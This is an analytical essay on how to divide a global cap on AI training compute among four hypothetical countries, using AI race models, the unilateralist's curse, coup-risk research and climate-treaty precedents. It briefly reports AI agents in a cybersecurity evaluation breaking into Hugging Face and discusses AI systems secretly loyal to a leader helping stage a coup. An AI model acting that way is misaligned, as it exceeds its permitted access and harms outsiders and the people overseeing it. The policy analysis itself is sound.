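Armstrong and colleagues leave compute out of their model. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to the problem of dividing a cap. In its model, firms split scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic if someone builds it. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

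When there are few firms, giving each one more resources can reduce the risk, because they can work on safety as well as speed. Small equal shares make it harder to do both. If A and D pooled their allowances for a frontier run, they would have no compute left for safety experiments.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead gives every laboratory its own compute, so each additional laboratory adds to the total. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario and fits the model to it, so these figures are not forecasts. The model is more useful for comparing policies. If a common rule limited how much compute all three laboratories put into making AI more capable, the critical period of development would last 69 months instead of 18, and the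 risk would fall from 75 to 6 percent. If only one laboratory slowed to that pace, the risk would still be 57 percent. On these assumptions, holding all three laboratories to the slower pace reduces the risk far more than removing one of them, which would leave it at 53 percent.

Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries at once, because none could get ahead. This is an argument for spreading knowledge, but it covers only accidents at domestic laboratories, not terrorists or foreign rivals.

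Restraint may also arise without a treaty. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Both race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high, and in between either outcome can last. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder, since a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues concluded instead that teams are safest when they know nothing, but their teams choose only once and cannot respond to what they learn. Countries under a treaty with regular inspections are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

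Other models also give reasons to doubt that competition always produces a race. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms may release AI too early to be first, or too late because each waits to learn from the other's experiments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium. In its model, the loser of a safe race receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Sharing the benefits of AI would reduce W and therefore the incentive to race.

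### The unilateralist's curse

The number of developers can matter even if none of them is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group whose members all want the common good and can each take a certain step alone. Every member estimates the step's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, a single member who is too optimistic is enough to cause the harm. The probability of that is

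P = 1 − F(−V)^N

where V is the true value of the step, N is the number of members and F(x) is the chance that a member's error is below x. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a lone decision-maker goes ahead wrongly 16 percent of the time. With two members the figure is 29 percent, and with four it is about half.

A frontier run that does more harm than good would fit this description if four governments could each approve such a run. The formula assumes that their errors are independent, so if all four rely on the same safety tests, it overstates how much having more governments raises the chance that one goes ahead. If their errors were identical, four governments would be no more likely to go ahead than one.

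Bostrom and colleagues propose that members share their evidence or apply a stricter standard. In one version of the model, a member should act alone only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 in a group of two, or 1 in a group of four. A vote would be more effective. If a run needed approval from three of the four countries, and their errors were independent, they would wrongly approve it only 1.4 percent of the time.

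The unilateralist's curse also affects treaties, because one member can block a step that needs everyone's consent. If a treaty has a true value of 1 and all four countries must ratify it, there is about an even chance that at least one of them wrongly refuses. The reasoning that favours a vote on dangerous training runs therefore also counts against requiring unanimity to start a treaty to limit them.

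### Non-proliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to limit the spread of the most dangerous AI capabilities mainly to prevent misuse by terrorist groups and small pariah states, which might use them to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid. Under their proposal, governments would protect model weights from theft and track AI chips much as they track uranium, while companies would build safeguards into their models. The US and China may agree on the need to keep such capabilities from terrorists. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from a Geneva security institute, reports that in May the US Treasury secretary said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models out of terrorists' hands.

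This is a weak reason to deny D an allowance, since D is neither a terrorist group nor a pariah state. Terrorists are also more likely to steal or download a model than to train one with 300 units of compute. The stronger worry is that model weights would be stored in more places, some of them badly guarded. A treaty could require every country to meet the same security standard before using its allowance, but D would need help paying for the security.

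Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence rather than non-proliferation between the major powers. They expect any state that tries to dominate others through AI to provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. More countries at the frontier would mean more projects that could provoke sabotage and more potential attackers. But leaving the frontier to A alone would look to the others much like a bid for dominance. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an American race to superintelligence would itself increase the risks of a great-power war, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy.

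### The dangers of concentration

Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to take over its own country. Today, anyone who wants to seize power needs the help of soldiers and officials, many of whom may refuse. Advanced AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to one leader could replace these people. A few executives or politicians might also have sole use of the best systems for hacking, strategy and weapons design.

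Davidson and colleagues consider such a takeover significantly more likely if there is only one frontier project. Nobody outside it would have the expertise to check its models for hidden loyalties. The government and the army would also depend on one supplier, so a single corrupted model could compromise both. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of projects to shrink as costs rise even without a cap, and a cap that left frontier runs to A alone would speed this up.

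Dividing compute among countries is only a partial remedy. A laboratory in C might have the skill to audit A's models, but A's army would be very unlikely to allow it. A second developer inside A would probably be a better check. National shares also do not prevent concentration within each country, since D's ruler could use all 250 units on AI for a loyal police force.

The leading developers are not reliably safe, which weakens the case for concentrating frontier compute among them. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

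The break-in shows that one of the richest and most experienced developers can endanger outsiders. This weakens the assumption that moving a run from an established developer to a newcomer must increase the danger. But one case is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen, and it doesn't show that a new laboratory in C would do better.

### Fairness as a condition of agreement

Excluding countries from the frontier may also be dangerous, because excluded countries can refuse to cooperate. Baer and colleagues make this realist point in defending Greenhouse Development Rights, arguing that fairness is morally required and that a climate treaty cannot succeed without it.

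Stauffacher applies similar reasoning to AI in a July 2026 paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation. According to a UN report that Stauffacher cites, 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the major international AI governance initiatives. Stauffacher argues that most of the world will reject binding rules on extreme risks if the countries that already have the technology seem to be keeping others from getting it, so an agreement on those rules must also provide access to AI.

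Nuclear diplomacy offers evidence on both sides. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty was also unequal, since it let five states keep their weapons, but almost every country joined. In return, it promised the others peaceful nuclear technology, though Stauffacher notes that many in the Global South think this promise has been poorly kept. The treaty's success suggests that countries will accept a lot of inequality if they fear the alternative more. But India and Pakistan stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and a few such exceptions could defeat an AI treaty.

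A fair allocation does not guarantee compliance. C could accept an equal share and still secretly train beyond it. But C has less reason to cheat if it would lose something valuable when inspectors caught it.

### Spreading capacity, access, income and control

Stauffacher distinguishes countries that want their own data centres from those that want to train frontier models. Domestic data centres mainly make a country more resilient and are largely compatible with international cooperation. National frontier programmes create competition that makes governments reluctant to accept safety limits. Training capacity is thus the most dangerous capacity to spread, because every country that has it can create a new dangerous model and decide how carefully to test it.

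The danger of access depends on the form it takes. If people in D use A's model through a hosted service, the provider can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. If they download the weights, a skilled user can remove the safeguards. Downloads give D more independence, so access that is fairer to D may also be easier to misuse. An older or smaller model would avoid much of this conflict for most clinics and schools.

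Sharing income adds almost no danger unless governments spend it on frontier training. Sharing control can reduce danger, as the vote by three of the four countries shows, but only if countries vote on whether a training run happens rather than each receiving the right to conduct one. A joint veto would also make it harder for A's leaders to use a frontier project for a coup.

### Frontier developers in the four-country example

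Equal per-capita shares don't necessarily increase the number of countries that can train at the frontier. Counting only units, and ignoring who has the chips, the main arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who can train at the frontier | Frontier runs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Current use, no cap | A and B | 5 |
| Greenhouse Development Rights | A | 2 |
| Contraction and convergence, year five | A, B and C | 3 |
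| Equal shares, no pooling or trade | C | 1 |
| Equal shares with pooling | C alone, A with D, B with C | 3 |
| Equal shares in one common project | All four together | 3 |
| Equal shares with free trade | A | 2 |

Without pooling or trade, equal shares reduce the number of countries at the frontier from two to one, country C. The danger would then come from C's inexperience and monopoly rather than from competition among many countries. Free trade gives that monopoly to A instead. Under contraction and convergence, the number of national developers peaks midway through the transition.

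Pooling spreads capacity the furthest, since all four governments would hold a frontier model if every partner kept a copy. Three separate projects could also race one another. One common project would avoid that race and use the same units for the same number of runs, but it would be a single point of failure. These counts would change as algorithms improved, unless governments tightened the cap.

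### How much risk fairness can justify

Suppose each run in a common project carries a 0.4 percent risk of catastrophe, and rivalry between three separate projects raises this to 0.5 percent. The yearly total then rises from about 1.2 to 1.5 percent. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the extra 0.3 percentage points amount to 3 million expected deaths a year, including 750,000 in D. Separate projects would give D somewhat more independence than a vote in a common one, but it is hard to see how that could justify the added risk to the people it is meant to benefit.

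Extra risk is easier to justify if a fairer division of compute prevents a greater danger. Suppose a secret, uninspected run carries a 3 percent risk of catastrophe. A division that adds 0.3 percentage points of risk then makes the world safer overall if it reduces the yearly chance of such a run by more than 10 percentage points. Whether it would depends on how governments behave, which can't be worked out from the race models.

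Some people value equality for its own sake and would accept a little more danger to get it. They can avoid the extra danger if they can achieve equality by stopping A's training runs instead of adding runs by D. A ban on frontier training would apply equally to both countries and lower the risk for both, although A would keep the models it already has.

The conflict between fairness and safety is therefore sharpest when A insists on continuing. A could then hardly object to a run in D just because it was risky, since A's own runs would impose the same kind of risk on D. A could object if D's developers were less careful, but that is a reason to hold every developer to the same safety standard. People in countries with no frontier runs could reasonably object to the runs in both A and D.

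## Allocation formulas and national pledges

Equal per-capita shares, contraction and convergence, and Greenhouse Development Rights all assume a treaty that fixes each country's limit. Governments can instead use pledge and review, in which each country sets its own target and the others assess it. Countries set their own targets under the Paris Agreement, while the Kyoto Protocol fixed limits, but neither treaty divides emissions by an equity formula.

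### How governments set the Kyoto targets

Governments set Kyoto's legally binding national targets by bargaining, not by applying a formula. The European Union had proposed that industrialised countries cut their emissions to 15 percent below 1990 levels, while the United States had proposed only a return to 1990 levels. They settled on cuts of 8 percent for the EU and 7 percent for the United States. Australia obtained permission to emit 8 percent more than in 1990, although its emissions per person were already among the highest in the world. That figure is hard to derive from any of the three climate schemes. Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, quotes two legal scholars who call the protocol "the product of mutual concessions".

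Brazil proposed dividing the industrialised countries' emissions cut according to how much each had contributed to warming, and the Africa Group proposed contraction and convergence. Governments adopted neither proposal and have never used an equity formula to divide the world's emissions.

One reason is that every government can work out before a vote what it would lose under a formula. In the four-country example, A would do far better under Greenhouse Development Rights than under equal per-capita shares, and C far worse. Where decisions require consensus, either government could block the rule it disliked. Bargaining instead lets a government plead special circumstances and present the result at home as a success.

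Governments accept formulas when the stakes are lower or their common institutions are stronger. The United Nations divides its regular budget mainly by ability to pay, with a negotiated ceiling of 22 percent on any one country's share. In 2009 the EU used income per person to set its members' 2020 targets for emissions outside its carbon market. The targets ranged from a 20 percent cut for the richest members to a 20 percent increase for the poorest. But the EU has courts that can enforce such targets and a common budget that can help members with the cost of meeting them.

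### Why Paris replaced targets with pledges

A country that exceeded its Kyoto emissions limit was supposed to lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne, but it could escape the penalty by refusing a target for the next period. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025), an article on what AI diplomacy can learn from climate talks, describes the American backlash against Kyoto's exemption for developing countries, including China. Politicians feared for American competitiveness. Months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that bound the United States without also setting commitments for developing countries.

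The Paris Agreement requires every country to submit a pledge and report on its progress, but not to meet that pledge. President Obama could therefore bring the United States into the agreement without a Senate vote. Countries submit new pledges every five years, and experts review their reports.

Harstad's model helps explain why governments might prefer this arrangement even though it demands less of them. Countries first decide whether to join an agreement and then negotiate how much to cut beyond what they would have done alone. When a country chooses its cut, it gives the other members' interests a weight w. Harstad represents Kyoto's conditional bargaining by w = 1, which means that a country counts the others' interests as fully as its own. Under pledge and review w is smaller, because no country's pledge depends on what the others offer. With n members, each one cuts

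x = w(n − 1)k

where k depends on the costs and benefits of cutting. For a given membership, a smaller w means smaller cuts. But a country will join only if the agreement does not ask too much of it, and in the model the largest agreement that holds together has about 1 + 2/w members:

| Weight on others' interests | Members | Cut by each | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2k | 6k |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2k | 10k |
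| 0.1 | 21 | 2k | 42k |

If all 21 countries in the last row had to join whatever the terms, conditional bargaining would produce ten times the total cut that pledging would. Pledging is therefore better only if it brings in many countries that would otherwise stay out. Harstad calculates that with 195 potential members, the committed countries would prefer pledges if they numbered 28 or fewer. Kyoto's first period had 37 countries with targets, and seven industrialised countries declined to take part in the second.

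The model fits this history well, but Harstad built it to do so, and it treats most differences between countries as unimportant. In *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, Eichner and Schopf (2021) compare the two treaties using a related model. They find that in a large set of cases, a Kyoto-style agreement would leave some countries better off and none worse off, despite having fewer members.

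### Evidence on pledge and review

The pledges are far too small for the goal the same governments chose. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compared them with the lowest path still available, on which warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8 °C and return to 1.5 °C by 2100. According to UNEP's summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), that path requires cutting emissions by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035. The new pledges, if fully delivered, would cut them by 11 to 15 percent. Even keeping warming below 2 °C requires a 24 percent cut.

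UNEP expects 2.6 °C of warming if countries deliver their pledges and continue with similar efforts, and 2.8 °C under current policies, according to Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026). A year earlier, the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.3 to 2.5 °C if countries fully delivered their pledges. UNEP attributes the worse outlook to the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and revised estimates of past emissions. New pledges hardly made a difference. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) also projects 2.6 °C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, and finds that collective action has essentially stalled for five years.

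Nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the Paris Agreement, so these figures do not prove that it failed. World emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 and have since grown by 0.8 percent a year. Cheaper solar and wind power explain part of that slowdown, and climate policies probably explain some of it too.

Researchers can make this comparison in a laboratory experiment, though not from history. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) divided 195 German students into groups of five. Each student had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep or contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid each member €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of that loss fell steadily, reaching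 zero at 100.

Between 50 and 100 chips, each additional chip cut the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, which was worth €0.40 to each player. Including the €0.05 payment, a red chip returned €0.45 to its contributor and €2.25 to the group. Everyone did best if all contributed, but each player could gain by contributing less.

The groups chose a target, the players announced pledges, and then they contributed in two rounds. Some groups had no review. In the others, players graded one another on the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6, either after the pledges, between the rounds or at the end. Review raised targets and pledges more than it raised contributions. In every version, average pledges fell short of the target and average contributions fell short of the pledges. Review at the end had the largest effect, with contributions 19 percent higher than without review,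 a difference of borderline statistical significance. It reduced the average chance of catastrophe from 84 to 62 percent. Players graded themselves more leniently than others did, giving themselves an average of 2.4 after the final round and receiving 3.6 from the other players.

Free riders did the most damage. Of the 39 groups, 11 contributed at least 75 chips, and only one of those 11 had a member who contributed five or fewer in the first round. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer had an average of 1.7 such members. When the other players saw someone holding back, they cut their own contributions.

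Students playing for about €20 may behave differently from governments, which also face some harder conditions. Barrett and Dannenberg's players could see exactly what everyone had given, whereas countries express their climate pledges in different units and from different baselines. Few governments could say what a limit on AI would cost them five years from now. Koch and Lange (2026), in *Making and breaking promises*, find that people who don't know what a promise will cost make cautious pledges, but that a review raises those pledges.

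### Formulas as yardsticks

Equity formulas now serve mainly as benchmarks for judging whether a country's pledge is too low. The US Climate Action Network, a coalition of campaign groups, used a successor to the Greenhouse Development Rights calculation to work out a fair American contribution for 2030. The result was a cut of 195 percent from 2005 emissions, with 70 percentage points coming from cuts at home and 125 from cuts the United States would pay for abroad. The government's pledge at the time was 50 to 52 percent.

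Because reviewers can choose among several formulas, a government can usually find one that flatters it. Suppose the four countries want to limit training to 1,000 units, and each pledges the largest allowance that any of the three climate schemes would give it:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per-capita shares | 50 | 200 | 500 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Contraction and convergence, halfway | 375 | 200 | 290 | 135 | 1,000 |
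| Greenhouse Development Rights | 750 | 153 | 70 | 27 | 1,000 |
| Each country's favourite | 750 | 200 | 500 | 250 | 1,700 |

Every government could cite a respectable principle, yet together they would cut 15 percent instead of 50. Formulas are more useful for identifying pledges that are inadequate under all of them. If country A pledged 1,200 units, reviewers could call the pledge inadequate without agreeing on a theory of justice.

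Courts have used formulas in this cautious way. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court relied partly on a national carbon budget that government advisers had calculated from Germany's share of world population. It found that the country's climate law left too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030. The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar calculation in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024). With equal emissions per person from 2020, Switzerland would have had 0.44 billion tonnes left for a two-in-three chance of keeping warming within 1.5 °C. This is its 0.11 percent share of world population multiplied by a global budget of 400 billion tonnes. Under its planned cuts, Switzerland would have used this up by about 2034.

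The court observed that Switzerland's strategy allowed more emissions than equal shares per person would, but it did not hold that human rights law entitles or limits countries to an equal per-capita budget. Switzerland violated the right to respect for private and family life partly because it had not quantified its remaining emissions through a carbon budget or an equivalent method. The government argued that no established method existed for calculating a national budget. The judges did not accept this as an excuse, but they left the choice of method largely to the state.

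The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in its non-binding advisory opinion of July 2025. It said that countries do not have unlimited discretion over their Paris pledges, which must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal. Under the opinion, a country's status as developed or developing can change over time, and its obligations depend on its past and current emissions, capabilities and circumstances. Greenhouse Development Rights uses similar criteria, but the court did not weight them or calculate national shares.

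Courts could assess climate pledges because governments had already agreed on a temperature goal and on differentiated duties. Governments have no equivalent agreements for AI, so a judge assessing whether A's 750 units were fair would have no agreed total to divide.

### When partial compliance helps

Cuts in emissions add up. If three of four equal emitters each cut 40 percent and the fourth does nothing, global emissions still fall by 30 percent. Some of this reduction may be lost as factories move to the fourth country or fuel becomes cheaper there, but the climate benefits from every tonne the others avoid.

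The least careful member of a group determines how safe the group is from some dangers. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island whose residents each build a stretch of sea wall. The island floods if the lowest stretch is too low, however high the others are. Protecting a jointly owned AI model from theft is similar, because a thief needs only one copy. If three owners guard their copies well and a fourth does not, the model is still easy to steal, even though average security is good.

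Accidents can fall into either category, depending on how likely they are. Suppose each of four careless countries has an independent 0.4 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 1.6 percent a year, and making three of them perfectly safe would reduce it to 0.4 percent. Partial compliance would remove three-quarters of the danger, much as it does with emissions. If each country instead had a 60 percent chance, the total would be 97 percent, and making three of them safe would reduce it only to 60 percent. People who think that advanced AI would probably escape human control therefore have stronger reason to distrust pledges than people who consider the risk of each run small.

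Small cuts can also achieve nothing because each frontier training run needs a large block of compute. If A and B each pledged to cut their compute by 10 percent, A would keep 1,260 units and B 360, which is still enough for the same five frontier runs a year between them.

A minimum standard that every country meets, such as a per-run ceiling or a rule for storing models, helps with the weakest-link problem. A binding treaty does not solve the problem if the careless country stays outside it. Equity therefore becomes partly a matter of self-interest, since A would gain from helping D pay for security.

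The pace of AI is a problem for both allocation formulas and national pledges. Kyoto and Paris both used five-year periods, but training compute that grows fivefold a year increases about 3,000-fold in five years. Kyoto also took more than seven years to enter into force. Governments can make and revise pledges more quickly, but they can weaken them just as quickly.

### Pledges at the AI summits

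Companies have already tried something like pledge and review. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each would define the level at which it considered risks intolerable and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Four more companies joined later. By METR's count, 12 companies had published such policies by the end of 2025.

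The commitments let each company choose its own threshold and included no penalty. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before it published detailed safety information. Google said it had kept its commitments. Outside groups now provide much of the review, and the Future of Life Institute gives companies letter grades. If companies respond to review as Barrett and Dannenberg's students did, grades will improve their promises more than their conduct.

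Governments have promised less. Perlo reports that the United States and Britain did not sign the Paris summit's declaration, which he calls watery. He wants the summits to move towards binding agreements and to have a text ready for when the risks become concrete. He notes that the first UN climate conference committed in 1995 to negotiating stronger measures, years before the scientific consensus was firm.

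The proposal closest to the climate model is a framework convention, in which governments first agree on general aims and procedures and add specific obligations later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews one by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues. It would move development above a "tolerable" level of risk to an international laboratory, and prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards exist. Scholefield and colleagues prefer a conditional treaty that would require audits of training runs above a compute threshold and let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This is stricter than the Paris Agreement because a government could not just set a generous target for its own developers.

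Their review does not cover global inequality, because the proposals they discuss do not directly apply to it. Most of these proposals specify what any developer may do, so questions about national shares hardly arise. A Paris-style AI agreement would raise such questions if governments pledged limits on their total training compute. Reviewers would then have to decide whether D's pledge to grow fivefold was more reasonable than A's to grow by a tenth.

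### An agreement that starts with the leading powers

Instead of a worldwide formula or worldwide pledges, the leading powers could make a deal and invite others to join, as in the MIRI draft treaty, which begins with a council of the United States and China. Climate diplomacy offers a partial precedent. In November 2014, the two countries announced their emissions targets together, which helped persuade others that a general agreement was possible a year later.

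A small founding group makes more sense for AI than for climate. China and the United States together produce less than half of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, but A and B use 90 percent of the compute in the four-country example. If they cut their combined use from 1,800 units to 800, the world would meet its cap of 1,000 even if C and D changed nothing. Harstad's model also gives little reason to use pledges in such a small group, because up to three countries will stay in an agreement that takes full account of one another's interests. Two founders would therefore gain nothing by committing to less.

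The founding AI powers could also offer newcomers chips and access to models, and withhold both from countries that refused to join. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that a climate club has to attract outsiders with trade or technology, because they benefit from its members' emissions cuts whether or not they join. In an earlier version of the paper, Harstad (2018) concludes that such benefits are valuable mainly because they let a coalition demand more of its members without losing them.

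The disadvantage is that C and D would have to accept terms they did not write. If A and B divided their 800 units in proportion to current use, A would keep 622 and could still make two frontier runs a year. C and D would have 200 units between them, and any growth would break the cap unless the founders cut further. C and D would have the most bargaining power if they negotiated together before they needed the founders' chips. They might then obtain a schedule for larger allowances, a vote on the cap or guaranteed access to A's models. If they waited until their data centres depended on those chips, A and B could threaten to cut off the supply.
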